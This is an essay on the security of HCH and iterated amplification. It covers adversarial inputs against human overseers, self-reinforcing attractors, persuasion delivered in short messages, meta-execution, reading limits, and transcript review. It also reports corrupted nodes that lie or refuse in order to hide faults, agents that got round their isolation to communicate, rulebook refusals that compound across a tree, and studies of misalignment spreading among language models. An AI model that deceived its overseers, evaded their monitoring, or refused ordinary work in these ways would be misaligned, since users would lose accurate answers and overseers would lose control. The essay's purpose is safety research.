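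A paragraph of text can contain advice even though it has no goals. Suppose some versions of the warning about power grids also contain advice to ask ten more copies for supporting evidence and to leave out objections that would only waste the user's time. Parents who follow this advice produce more warnings, and more convincing ones, so these versions become common. Eventually the tree collects evidence and suppresses criticism, much as a person determined to spread the warning would. Nobody asked for a campaign about power grids, whereas in the bookings example somebody did ask which plan had the highest score.

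Christiano thought researchers could probably solve this by making the group more reliable and harder to attack, since those methods work on groups as well as individuals. But he said they lacked the tools to analyse the problem, and that it felt "pretty complicated and confusing". Voting, for example, can stop the warning if three copies work separately and only one receives it, because the other two can outvote that copy. But in Christiano's version the copies discuss their proposals before voting, so the one with the warning may win over the other two, since the warning has spread this far by being persuasive.

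Experiments might help more. One commenter suggested that HCH is especially vulnerable because its members rarely test their claims against the world, and asked Wentworth about a version where they could run experiments on many of the subquestions. Wentworth said this would make him a lot more optimistic. He imagined copies of himself working in small teams with forums and bounties, more like a society than a tree, and thought they would probably cope with this kind of selection because they would be watching for it. He wasn't confident, though, and was far more pessimistic about most other people. He suspected that most people think a society of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are wrong.

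Rohin, who disagreed with Wentworth about bureaucracies, accepted that selection could become a major problem. But he didn't think there was good real-world evidence that selection alone makes teams not worthwhile. This is a reasonable reply about teams of ordinary size, but the argument above gets stronger as the tree grows.

### The universal answer

In the comments on Christiano's post, cousin_it raised an extreme version of the problem. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer.

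This could fit the definition of HCH, which is a fixed point of a procedure that starts with a huge table listing an answer to every possible question. A person takes each question in turn, looks up whatever else they want in the table, and writes their own answer in a new table. If the new table is identical to the old one, it is a fixed point. A table of sensible answers might qualify, but so would a table with the universal answer in every entry, provided the person always looks something up, because they would read that answer, believe it and write it down again.

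Charlie Steiner, who has written several posts about HCH, compares this to a scene in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Harry has a time machine and wants the two prime factors of 181,429. He plans to read a note from his future self with two numbers on it. If they multiply to 181,429, he will send the same note back; otherwise he will send back the next pair to try. He reasons that the only note consistent with this plan has the right factors, 397 and 457. But the note he finds says "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in shaky handwriting, and he is so frightened that he copies it out and sends it back, which is also consistent because the note he sends matches the one he received.

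Christiano accepted cousin_it's point, since HCH can have several solutions when the subquestions don't shrink. He replied that if one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out.

A tree of finite depth has only one solution if each copy always responds to the same material in the same way. Ought describes a version with a limit on the total number of calls, and describes HCH as the result of removing that limit. With a limit, the nodes at the bottom have nobody to consult, so their answers depend only on the person and the question. Those answers determine what their parents write, and so on up to the root. The universal answer can therefore appear in this tree only if some copy writes it without having read it first.

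This removes the circularity, but the danger remains. Suppose each node has an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing the universal answer unaided. As with the corrupted nodes, the chance that this happens somewhere in the tree is 0.67. But every node above that one repeats the answer, so the chance that the user receives it is also 0.67.

Training could make such answers more likely. A model that imitates people scores well when those people are easy to predict. Steiner worried that if they read answers from other copies of the model, training could reward answers that make them more predictable. The universal answer would do this best, because everyone who reads it writes the same thing. He thought preventing this might require expensive training examples in which real people did much of the work.

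### Habits that repair themselves

Steiner borrows the idea of an attractor from the mathematics of systems that change step by step. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble, which rolls back there after a small push. In HCH, an attractor is a fairly small set of texts where someone who reads one will write another from the set. His example is very sad text, if reading it makes people write something very sad themselves. He doesn't expect the real problem to look like brainwashing.

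This definition fits the first question each node asks, since the node has seen only its own question by then. Designers already want these questions to reach one attractor, which is to ask nothing further. Answers are harder to analyse because a node's reply also depends on its question and on what other copies told it. For answers, Steiner therefore requires only that a person who reads one of the texts will probably write another, so the pattern may eventually die out.

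Steiner expects the strongest attractors to "look like ordinary human nature, just turned up to 11", because they have to survive imperfect copying. A sad story can survive a careless retelling, since a reader who finds it sad may restore some of the sadness the last person left out. A precise pattern of flashing lights that made people reproduce it would be a very weak attractor, because one copying mistake could break the effect.

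His candidates include ways of framing a problem, emotional styles, arguments that everyone should be working on something else, jokes too funny not to share, and seductive conspiracy theories, which he thinks are the only ones that are automatically bad. But any of them could make the tree's answers worse, because they last by exploiting human psychology rather than by being well reasoned.

A framing could spread this way in the power-grid example even if no one wrote anything false. Suppose one copy describes the controller as a security problem. Its parent asks several more copies about hackers, gets several pages back, and reports on security to the next copy up. The root may then give the user a thorough account of hacking, though no one has asked what the controller does in a heatwave.

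If Steiner is right, the tree can go wrong without an enemy or a powerful search program, because human nature already acts as the search. The risk grows each time people pass something on, and having each parent reword messages won't remove it. Someone inspecting any single node might find nothing wrong. By contrast, a hostile input like those Udell described acts on the node that reads it and may depend on exact wording.

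Steiner told Udell that changes to the system may well get rid of a bad attractor, whereas hostile inputs are almost impossible to eliminate. Udell largely accepted this. He said he had been thinking of texts that work like flashing lights, and that the point about self-repair had changed his view significantly. He agreed that hostile inputs would matter less as long as the tree didn't create adversaries of its own.

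Another commenter objected that if imitations of alignment researchers would end up in a strange attractor, the researchers themselves are presumably heading for it too. Someone replied that everyone in HCH has the same psychology, and that a message to another copy carries much less than a person remembers the next day. The commenter suggested filling the tree with many different people, such as the whole AI safety community. That would probably weaken some attractors, since a joke that one person can't resist may bore another.

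It would help less with a problem Steiner raises about philosophical questions. Suppose the person at the root knows that their outlook may be wrong, and asks the tree for any argument that might change their mind. The arguments that reach them will be those that other copies found worth passing on, so the request, though sensible, also exposes them to whatever arguments spread best. Steiner thinks that this limits how far a tree can safely search for such arguments, and that its philosophical conclusions would depend heavily on luck.

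### Drift in groups of language models

Researchers can watch patterns like these develop by having language models pass text to one another. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps in which each copy of a model reworded the text it received, continued it, or wrote a new text inspired by it. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and measured properties such as length and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language).

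To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line predicting each property's value at the end of the chain from its value at the start. If the slope is 0.2, for example, two texts that start 10 points apart end only 2 points apart on average. The slopes implied an attractor for every model, task and property. This test is easy to pass, because a chain whose final text was unrelated to its starting text would also pass. But some of the convergence was clear, as toxicity quickly fell to near zero.

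An attractor needn't be harmful, since falling toxicity is a good result, but it can be hard to predict from a single step. When the models used texts as inspiration, Mistral-7B seemed less toxic than Llama3-8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B was much less toxic. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they only reworded it. If the same holds for people, a tree that multiplies numbers should drift less than one that gives advice.

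*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studied groups of identical models, which are like HCH in that the people in HCH are also identical. The models in each group interacted until they agreed on one of two words. The paper compared the word that a model preferred at the start with the word that groups settled on over 1,000 runs. Sometimes the group exaggerated the individual preference, sometimes it reversed it, and sometimes it developed a preference that no individual had. Testing a single copy would therefore have been a poor guide to how the group behaved.

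Steiner's guess about framings and style also has some support. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), neutral models discussed four topics with varying numbers of biased ones. The larger the share of biased models, the more the neutral models' explanations resembled theirs. The neutral models' language converged faster and more completely than their opinions. A parent in a tree might likewise reject a copy's conclusion but still describe the problem in that copy's terms.

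Attitudes can shift as well. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had models play more than 3,500 three-player games in which they talked and then chose whether to cooperate. Before and after each game, the researchers asked a player with neutral instructions yes-or-no questions about its attitudes. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in its agreement with statements that the end justifies the means.

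| Model | All three players neutral | Other players: one benevolent, one malicious |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +19 | +28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +10 | +31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −3 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7 | −7 |

Two of the models became more ruthless even when nobody had told any player to be malicious. Repeating the original instructions every turn didn't help, and DeepSeek's score rose by 36 points under that condition. The rise almost disappeared when the researchers also reminded the model of attitudes it had expressed before the game. Differences this large between models make it hard to predict what people would do. The players were also competing, unlike the nodes in HCH. Chang and colleagues attribute part of the drift to long conversations, which weaken the influence of a model's instructions, whereas each node in the plain tree starts fresh.

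The experiments with chains are more relevant to people, because psychologists have used the same design with human volunteers since the 1930s, and Perez and colleagues cite human studies in which retellings also converged. But their models weren't given a question to answer or a reason to reject what they received. A parent expecting a number for a cable can notice that a warning about power grids doesn't answer the question. None of these experiments measured how often a careful person would pass the warning on anyway. If each parent consults ten copies, passing it on even one time in five would be enough for the problem to grow with every level.

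## Limiting what each person may read

A threat or a compelling argument can corrupt a copy only if the copy reads it. Since voting can't stop such attacks, Christiano wanted to control what each copy reads. His plan for security amplification was to split every input into pieces so simple that no single piece could be an attack. The tree would then be harder to attack than any copy in it.

Suppose we can score questions by complexity, and the simplest attack on one person scores 40. The tree splits each question into basic questions that it can't split further, none of which scores above 25. It can then break anything that scores 40 or more into safe pieces before anyone reads it, so an attack on the tree has to be more complicated than an attack on a person. Designers could next build a tree whose members are trees, and repeat this until the remaining attacks are too complicated for anyone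 to find. Christiano wanted each round to multiply the attacker's work. If each round doubled it, 20 rounds would multiply it by about a million.

This plan needs a way to split questions and a way to measure their complexity. Designers also need good reasons to believe that splitting always makes complicated questions simpler and that the simplest questions are safe. The person must also be fairly hard to attack. If everyday questions corrupt them, splitting won't help, because the pieces will be everyday questions too.

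### Answering a question that nobody reads

Meta-execution is Christiano's method for splitting a question without reading it first. Each copy sees a short text containing pointers to material it hasn't read. The copy can open a pointer, pass it to someone else unopened, or include it in an answer. In an example from Ought, pointer #1 hides a whole question. Opening #1 shows only "The question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Opening #2 shows that the word starts with letter #4, and only someone who opens #4 sees the letter R.

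To explain how this could stop an attack, Christiano imagines a person who fails badly whenever they see the phrase "not playing solitaire". Suppose a user gives the tree a note that reads "Anna is not playing solitaire" and asks "Is Anna playing solitaire?" The tree could answer as follows:

1. The root sees "Answer question #1 using note #2". It asks other copies what kind of statement each one is, without opening either.
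2. The copies handling the note pass on its words one at a time. Someone reads "Anna" and reports a name, someone else reads "not" and reports a negation, and others report that the last two words describe an activity. The root receives "person #3 is not doing activity #4".
3. Other copies treat the question in the same way, and the root receives "is person #5 doing activity #6?"
4. The root asks whether #3 and #5 are the same person, and whether #4 and #6 are the same activity. Other copies compare the words in pairs, such as "solitaire" with "solitaire", and answer yes both times.
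5. The root replies "No".

Several people read "not", "playing" or "solitaire", but nobody read the whole phrase. The root would have acted the same way if the note had been about Tom mowing the lawn. Ought points out that a system can store a response like this and reuse it whatever is behind the pointers.

Christiano also considers a harder case, in which the person fails if they think of the phrase. Someone who reads "solitaire" might think of it by chance. He suggests that the copies choose their wording partly at random, which would make it difficult for an attacker to steer them towards a particular unusual phrase. If a copy still happened to think of it, the failure would be rare and random, and voting can deal with such failures. Neither measure would help if a common phrase like "one more" made the person fail.

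Some judgments can't be split, because people don't know how they reach them. For these, Christiano would ask copies about many variations of the same case and look for reasons to distrust their intuition. If a thought experiment convinces someone that an action is extraordinarily important, this should count as evidence, but not overwhelming evidence.

Reading a long letter one word at a time would take far too much work. Christiano proposes spreading the splitting over several rounds of training, so that the tree first learns to handle a letter as a set of sentences, and later to handle a sentence as a set of words.

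People can try all this without any AI. Christiano proposed choosing a simple idea and testing whether a person could make decisions through meta-execution without ever coming across it, even if someone else picked inputs designed to bring it up. He had spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution for a programming project, which made him more optimistic, but he expected it would be hard to tell whether the method improved security. He published the proposal in October 2016 and later added a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own.

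### Measuring complexity

Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely it is to come up at random. He imagines a well-meaning person who makes up questions in various ways, such as typing random characters or asking about something that happened to them. Half the time, the person makes up a question by this same process, imagines the tree answering it, and picks one of the subquestions that come up. If µ(Q) is the probability that the process produces the question Q, then its complexity is

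k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A question with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in a million has about 20. "How are you?" is simple because people ask it often, while a string of ten random letters is complex because hardly anyone would come up with that exact string.

The subquestion method lets us work out when splitting makes a question simpler. Suppose the subquestion Q′ could come from any of several parent questions, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and each parent has N subquestions. The process uses this method with probability ½, makes up the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ), and then picks Q′ with probability 1/N. Multiplying these together and adding up all the possible parents gives

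µ(Q′) ≥ Σµ(Qᵢ) / (2N).

The probability may be higher than this because the process could also produce Q′ in some other way. If there are M equally likely possible parents, taking logarithms gives k(Q′) ≤ k(Q) − log₂(M/2N), where Q is any one of the parents.

Suppose each question has 16 subquestions, so that 2N is 32. A subquestion with 1,024 possible parents is at least 32 times as likely as each of them, and so at least 5 bits simpler. With 32 possible parents, we know only that it is no more complex than they are. With 16, by the formula it could be up to one bit more complex, so there is no guarantee that splitting has helped.

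For instance, a copy might ask "When did #1 happen?" while working out whether some event helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a result of the Spanish flu. The question is simple by this measure because many other questions could lead to it, so anyone who sees it learns little about where it came from. But a copy who can't guess the original question is like the person who had to translate *sa pipe* without seeing the letter. In this calculation, the security comes from the loss of context, so if the parent adds context to prevent such mistakes, fewer parents could have asked that question, and the guarantee gets weaker or disappears.

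Christiano extends the measure to attackers who pick each question Q with some probability η(Q). The complexity of such an attack is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)), which is roughly the number of bits of selection needed to turn random questions from µ into the attacker's questions. Suppose 1,000 different threats would work, each with probability 1 in 10¹² under µ. An attacker who insists on one particular threat needs about 40 bits of selection, while one who accepts any of them needs only about 30. A person with many rare weaknesses can therefore be much easier to attack than the rarity of each one suggests.

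Christiano was sure this definition was wrong and expected researchers to find a better one. He thought a good method of splitting questions should give any small group of subquestions many different parents outside the group. Otherwise, a few questions could keep leading to one another without getting any simpler, and an attacker could aim for them.

### Ten words or two

Christiano's two estimates, 10⁸ as probably safe and 10³⁰ as probably unsafe, refer to how many random questions people could draw without finding an attack. He isn't sure where attacks would start to appear between them. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders treats them as the number of different inputs that a node might receive. His conversions cover letters and pixels as well as words:

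| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Words of ordinary English | 10 | 38 |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

The figures for ordinary English are optimistic because they assume typical sentences, which an attacker has no reason to write. Ten words give only 10⁸ possibilities if each word is about as predictable as a choice between six equally likely ones, which may be roughly true of a typical sentence. But a tree that accepts any ten words from the vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁴⁰ possible inputs, far more than the number that worried Christiano.

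Udell writes that Christiano considers a sentence of about six common English words guaranteed to be safe, and cites Saunders. Saunders gives no such figure, and the only six in his list is a number of pixels. By his conversion, six words of typical English have about 60,000 possibilities, which is well inside the safe range. But six arbitrary words from his vocabulary have 10²⁴, which is in the range where Christiano was unsure. Keeping six freely chosen words within 10⁸ combinations would limit the vocabulary to 21 words. "Guaranteed" is also too strong, since Christiano was guessing.

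These numbers also show roughly how big the tree would have to be. A question with a probability of 1 in 10³⁰ has a complexity of about 100 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 10⁸ has about 27. If every split removes 5 bits, getting from the first to the second takes 15 levels. If each split produces 16 subquestions, the bottom level would have 16¹⁵ nodes, more than a billion billion.

### A hundred million random questions

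Christiano thought people could test the lower figure directly. He estimated that someone who makes up a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to reach 100 million. But he expected people looking for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. Ten such people could do the equivalent search in five years at the low end of that range, or in less than three weeks at the high end. They could also write methods that each generate many questions, and then test only the suspicious ones. Christiano would be surprised if they found an attack that worked on a careful person who had been warned about the known dangers. If they did, he thought designers could probably train the person to resist it.

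Suppose the testers draw 100 million questions independently from µ and none of them is an attack. If attacks have a total probability of p under µ, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 per cent once p is above about 3 × 10⁻⁸. So the testers could conclude, at 95 per cent confidence, that attacks have a total probability of less than about 3 in 100 million.

Even at the upper limit of 3 in 100 million, the tree of 1,111,111 nodes would have only about a 3 per cent chance of meeting an attack if its questions resembled random draws from µ. A tree of ten billion nodes could still meet 300 attacks. The result also offers little protection against an attacker, who can look for a question that µ would produce only once in 10¹² draws and send it on purpose. A targeted search is more relevant to that danger, but the limit doesn't apply to it because its questions don't come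 from µ.

The testers also have to recognise an attack. They could easily spot a person who panics, but someone who has decided to mislead the user might behave normally for the rest of the test.

If designers limited each person to a fixed list of 100 million inputs, they could check every input and wouldn't need to rely on µ. At 15 minutes per input, this would take 25 million hours, or 12,500 working years. A very large organisation could do that, but nobody could check 10³⁰ inputs.

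### A table instead of a person

Once a person has responded to every input on the list, a table of those responses could replace the person. Saunders concludes from this in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that anyone who doubts that copies of a table could do some job should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth overseers could do it, however wise the person is.

The scheme works only if the table contains what Christiano calls a universal core, a small set of simple questions whose answers, combined often enough, suffice for arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. He points out that if human reasoning is universal at all, some core must exist, because the set of all questions a person can put into words in a lifetime would be one. But that set is far too big to check. Nobody has found a small one, and finding one seems to require a better understanding of intelligence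 than anyone has.

A tree can run any computer program if each person looks up one rule at a time, but a table of such rules only lets the tree carry out a program that somebody has supplied. A tree that is supposed to do new research has to work out for itself what to do next. To use the table as a tiny core for such a tree, the designers would have to put that ability into the table's simple answers.

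Christiano expected the core to contain something like a description of how people make progress on hard philosophical questions, such as which theory of rational choice is correct, rather than answers to them. Saunders saw some reason for hope here, because describing a process that would eventually find the right theory may be easier than finding the theory, even if the process is much too slow to run. Saunders also lists this as one of the hard problems that researchers would have to solve before they could start training. With high-bandwidth overseers, researchers could leave more of it to the people in the tree, who could read a summary of a difficult decision and use their judgment.

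Strict reading limits take away one of the main attractions of iterated amplification. In an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work, Daniel Dewey had argued that a system that learns to reason in ways people endorse should cope better with unexpected problems than one that depends on researchers solving every important problem of reasoning in advance. Saunders thinks this argument no longer applies to a tree with such limits, because people would first have to work out how to reason in explicit steps, and the system would then learn those steps from them.

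One commenter under Saunders's post welcomed the change because explicit reasoning is easier to predict than intuition and might outperform it if the tree is big enough. After more thought, the commenter expected the tasks to be "absolutely tiny" and to need so much structure around them that people might hardly understand it. That would remove much of the benefit, because designers can't predict a system from explicit steps they don't understand.

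Another participant said the field desperately needed complete worked examples of meta-execution, but was reluctant to attempt one. If they got stuck, they wouldn't know whether they hadn't tried hard enough, lacked the skill, had gone wrong several steps earlier, or were attempting something impossible. The example about Anna needed many people to answer a question a child could answer at a glance, and its procedure works only on very simple sentences. Interest also faded. Someone who later searched LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" found only one passing reference in the previous three years.

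### Getting help from a less secure tree

If people can't find a core themselves, a tree might find one for them. A commenter on Saunders's post proposed building an ordinary high-bandwidth tree, in which people can read as much as they like, and asking it to design a core for a more restricted tree. The high-bandwidth tree would be less secure, but it would have only one job and be exposed to fewer inputs.

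A second commenter worried that if a dangerous input corrupted the high-bandwidth tree, the tree could hide the same input in the core it designed, where the people checking the core would read it. The reply was that the tree might be small enough to avoid corruption. A tree with 10²⁰ nodes might be almost certain to fail, while one with 10¹⁵ might be safe and still able to design a good core. If one node in 10¹⁸ becomes corrupted at random, the smaller tree has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a corrupted node, and the larger one would contain about 100. But nobody knows the real failure rate, or how large a tree would have to be to find a core that human researchers can't.

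Saunders sees other uses for the high-bandwidth tree. If no better method is ready, developers could use it for a limited time and a limited range of tasks, provided they can tell how large it can get before it fails. Experiments with it are also informative, because people who can't divide a problem into large pieces won't be able to divide it into small ones.

There might also be a useful compromise between the two designs. A commenter under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* expected that a tree would be competent but might turn against its users if it showed people a lot, and would have good intentions but make bad mistakes if it showed them very little. The commenter wasn't sure whether any limit in between would make both competence and intentions good enough. Christiano's figures allow for such a limit, since the range he was unsure about covers 22 powers of ten. But people may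 need far more than 38 words to understand a user, and then every useful limit would be in the range he considers unsafe.

### Persuasion in instalments

Udell supports reading limits because they would stop a corrupted node from sending its parent the whole argument or threat that corrupted it. He suggests thinking of the shortest argument that ever changed your mind about what matters, which for most people would probably be longer than a sentence. But a commenter on his paper pointed out that a short message only has to get the parent to ask for more. The commenter thought changing someone's outlook in pieces of 280 characters would be difficult but not implausible.

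For example, someone who asks whether a power grid controller is safe might receive the reply "Yes, but the operator is hiding deaths." A conscientious person would ask about the deaths. The next reply might be "Forty last winter. Ask who approved it", and the one after that "Your user did. Ask what they plan next." Every message has fewer than ten words, and each question is one we would want a careful person to ask. After a dozen exchanges, the person might decide that the user is dangerous and stop helping, even if none of it is true.

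A limit on each message therefore isn't enough. If one message can take 10⁸ values, a sequence of four can take 10³², which is above the figure Christiano considered unsafe. The limit has to apply to everything a person sees while working on a question. Ought proposes this kind of limit, with a fixed size for the visible part of each person's workspace, including any notes from earlier workers. But a total limit is much stricter than a limit on each message. With 10⁸ possibilities in total, a person could read about ten words of ordinary English, including the question, the notes and every reply.

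A strict limit on each person's total reading would prevent anyone from reading the whole story about the deaths. One worker might still write its conclusion in the notes, as "User approved deaths", and the next would start from there. This is probably less dangerous than reading the full conversation, since a stranger's three-word claim is easy to doubt. But the new worker can't check the evidence without exceeding the limit, and has to ask other people with the same limit to evaluate it.

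Reading limits also do little to stop a corrupted node from lying. A node that wants to sabotage the power grid only has to reply "safe", which fits within any limit. Its parent can't read a full explanation, so the parent has to rely on other nodes to check the answer. Those nodes will probably catch the lie if corruption is rare and random, but this requires the limit to have already kept attacks away from most of them.

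A limit must also hold in practice. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate.

### When every piece is harmless

Even a perfect reading limit protects only the people in the tree. They can still carry out a dangerous computation together, because its steps can be arbitrarily short. No reading limit would forbid someone to look up one rule of a computer program. Christiano's example of a tree that starts working against its user begins with the question "What does the user want?", which is only five words long.

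Meta-execution could make this failure harder to notice, because the pointers that hide possible threats from a person also hide deception. The person who compared the two plans for the freelance designer's bookings could at least have seen that one of them involved telling her too late. With pointers, they might see only "plan #1 scores 6,000 and plan #2 scores 10,000", and even a well-meaning person would have no reason to object to choosing the larger number.

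Christiano treats this as a separate problem. Security amplification is supposed to remove weaknesses that come from the person, and he says it won't remove those that the training process adds.

The splitting procedure can also have weaknesses. In a discussion of Christiano's training methods, a commenter compared meta-execution to programming, since people have to break a task into steps and can make mistakes. An attacker could exploit those mistakes without corrupting anyone. Similarly, on some websites, text that a visitor types into a form can end up running as a command. In the tree, a note might contain the sentence "The answer to question #1 is yes", and a badly designed procedure could treat this as a reply from another copy rather than as part of the note. Each person would have handled their few words correctly. The mistake would be in how the pieces fit together, and the reading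 limit prevents any one person from seeing enough of them to find it.

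## Having the tree check its own reasoning

Somebody has to look at more than one piece to catch a mistake in how the pieces fit together. In a tree, the only people available to do this are copies of the same person, usually with the same 15-minute limit.

### Asking about the question first

The copy who received *sa pipe* could have asked what the words were for before translating them. A defender of HCH suggested this kind of check in the comments on "The Plan", an earlier post in which Wentworth dismissed HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Nodes would ask at every step whether they might have misunderstood a question, and follow references back to their parents for context. The copy could then read the letter, learn about the funeral and translate the idiom correctly. A node could also ask another copy whether a subquestion is safe before anyone tries to answer it.

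The defender suggested that the root pass a hard question unchanged to many teams instead of splitting it straight away, because a mistake at the root would affect everything below it. The teams would try different approaches and criticise one another's work, as scientists do. In theory, HCH doesn't have to be efficient, so the tree could spend more than 99 per cent of its time on checks like these. If only 1 per cent of the work goes into the answer itself, the example tree's 139 working years become 13,900.

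Following references is risky, because a copy who can read the parent's letter can also read any threat in it. The checks also depend on what the copies happen to think of, such as the smoke alarm in the question about toast.

A critic in the thread objected that whenever somebody raised a problem with HCH, defenders answered that the people in the tree could do something about it, which implied "some giant unstated list of things the humans need to do". The critic wanted to see the list in advance, since people don't reliably think of the right questions on the spot. The root could start by asking other copies what to ask, but they would have the same difficulty, and it isn't clear where a complete list would come from.

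The defender agreed that there was an unstated list and said this was the reason for putting people in the tree, since designers who could write everything down would hardly need them. The defender was fairly confident that a hand-picked team with a couple of weeks and its own tree to consult would find the necessary precautions, or better ones. The critic answered that the team couldn't tell whether it had found them, because people notice a missing question only if they already know it belongs there. For example, someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't identify people who can, so delegating the choice doesn't help.

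The people who answered GPT-5-mini's subtasks about gardening advice were in the same position, since they couldn't see that nobody was checking for deception.

The critic admitted that the same argument applies to our own thinking, which nobody can check against a complete list either. So the lack of a list doesn't show that a tree would do worse than one person thinking for a very long time. Without one, though, designers can't tell whether it would just by watching the tree work. The defender was less sure about iterated amplification, where such elaborate checks would be impractical during training.

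### Questions the tree refuses

Designers can at least write down part of the list. In Udell's proposal, people follow a rulebook while producing the training examples, so that the model learns to follow it too. The rulebook bans unconstrained searches and lets people reply that they can't safely explore a question. Udell suggests this reply for politics and decision theory. He accepts a less capable tree in exchange for a more reliable one.

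Udell thinks a rulebook with broad bans can work even if its writers don't foresee every danger. If the rules ban a whole kind of proof search, for example, nobody has to know which proof contains a threat.

But broad bans also rule out useful work. Suppose the tree is examining the power grid controller, and one node has to say which neighbourhoods should lose power first in a shortage. The node refuses because the question is political. If its parent then leaves the question out, the user gets a safety report that omits who would lose air conditioning in a heatwave.

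Refusals would also add up. If nodes refuse one subquestion in 10,000, the tree of 1,111,111 nodes will produce about 111 refusals. If each parent who receives a refusal also refuses, the user will almost certainly get no answer. If parents carry on, they have to guess how much the missing piece mattered. A corrupted node could exploit this by refusing to report a fault in the controller, which would hide the fault from the user without an outright lie.

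Wei Dai quoted the writer Jason Crawford, who had asked how moral and social progress could keep up with progress in science and technology. Dai objected that a tree that does centuries of scientific research but refuses political questions would make that harder. Udell agreed that the tree couldn't help with politics. He thought people reason so badly about politics that it should wait for a second generation of AI systems, which the tree would help design. But deciding what those systems should do, and for whom, is also a political question. Udell's users would have to answer it alone, as they would if a rival asked them about threats.

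Another commenter doubted that a model would keep to the rulebook. Sometimes a person would have a stronger reason to break a rule than in any of the training examples. Some models would follow the rule anyway and others wouldn't, and the examples don't determine which kind training produces. Udell agreed, and said he had come to think that iterated amplification depends on very powerful tools for inspecting models.

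### Reviewing finished work

In 2019, Christiano proposed a way for the tree to look for problems that nobody has listed in advance. It reviews a transcript, which is a record of all the questions, subquestions and answers that led to a reply. Before the reply goes any further, other copies do the following:

1. They look for the best argument that something is wrong with the transcript.
2. They decide whether, in light of that argument, the reply is unsafe to use.
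3. They repeat the check until there are three verdicts, and the majority decides.
4. If the majority objects, the parent receives a special symbol instead of the reply.

Nodes normally trust the answers they get from other copies, but the reviewers treat the transcript as possibly hostile. Reviewers can consult copies of their own, whose work goes through the same kind of review. As with ordinary subquestions, this works only if the reviews get smaller until one person can complete a review alone.

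A review might well have caught the problem with the freelance designer's bookings. The copy who compared £6,000 with £10,000 only had to say which was larger, but a reviewer would have to say what was wrong with the plan, and could see from the transcript that the extra £4,000 comes from telling the designer too late.

Voting also suits this task better than career advice, because a reply is either safe to use or it isn't. If an ordinary piece of work has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted at random, a review that takes 100 times as much work has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. The chance that at least two of three reviews are corrupted is then about three in 100 million, so the majority verdict is more reliable than the work being reviewed. But if a review takes 1,000 times as much work, that chance rises to about three in a million, and the verdict is less reliable than the work.

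Someone later tried to explain the idea by imagining a tree that advises on social welfare. After a decade of good advice, it proposes turning everyone's skin blue because this scores well on all its measures. A human board can't think of a decisive objection and approves the plan, with terrible results. Reviewers would have looked for objections outside the tree's own measures, such as in health records or in what literature suggests about people's attachment to their bodies.

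A commenter asked how this was better than telling the human board to be more careful. The explanation's author replied that it separates risk analysis from the system that makes the proposals. That is an advantage, since a group that invents its own measures will tend to judge its plans by them. But the author wrote of the whole scheme, "I would barely say it exists," and admitted that nobody had defined what counts as "problematic".

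### Knowing whatever the work knows

Reviewers who understand a piece of work less well than whoever produced it may miss what is wrong with it. An AI system might write a novel by copying from an obscure book, and its overseer can't read every book, so the plagiarism goes unnoticed. Christiano wanted an overseer that would know about the plagiarism because the system does. He calls such an overseer universal, which is a different idea from the universal answer and the universal core.

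In *Towards formalizing universality*, he attempts a definition. To find out what the overseer believes, we ask it. The computation it oversees might hide things, so we consider every reasonable way of working out what it believes. From a chess program's moves, for example, we might conclude that it believes black will win a certain line of play. The overseer's beliefs dominate the computation's if, whatever we learn about both, we would always side with the overseer. In symbols, this is

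𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Here X is any quantity we care about, 𝔼¹ stands for the overseer's estimates, 𝔼² for the computation's, and 𝔼 for our own. Φ is anything we might learn about the two sets of estimates. Suppose the reviewers put the chance of a blackout this winter at 20 per cent, while the transcript they are reviewing implies 1 per cent. If the reviewers dominate, our best guess is 20 per cent, even if we started with a different figure.

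No single overseer could understand every possible computation, so the overseer has to become more powerful along with whatever it oversees. Christiano hopes it would need to be only slightly more powerful than what it oversees.

Christiano hopes that universal reviewers can deal with harmful patterns that arise within the tree. If something in the tree is trying to trick people, in some sense it knows why the trick should work. Universal reviewers would know this too, and would block it. The definition of universality guarantees only that we wouldn't expect the trick to succeed, which Christiano concedes "isn't as good as actually knowing that C won't succeed", where C is the computation.

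Some patterns don't depend on any knowledge to spread, though. The jokes and ways of framing a problem in Steiner's list survive because people like to repeat them, and perhaps no one has worked out why. Christiano's partial answer is that the overseer should understand the whole selection process as well as its result. For the warning about power grids, reviewers would have to understand why it got through when 99 others didn't, so they would need to compare messages from across the tree.

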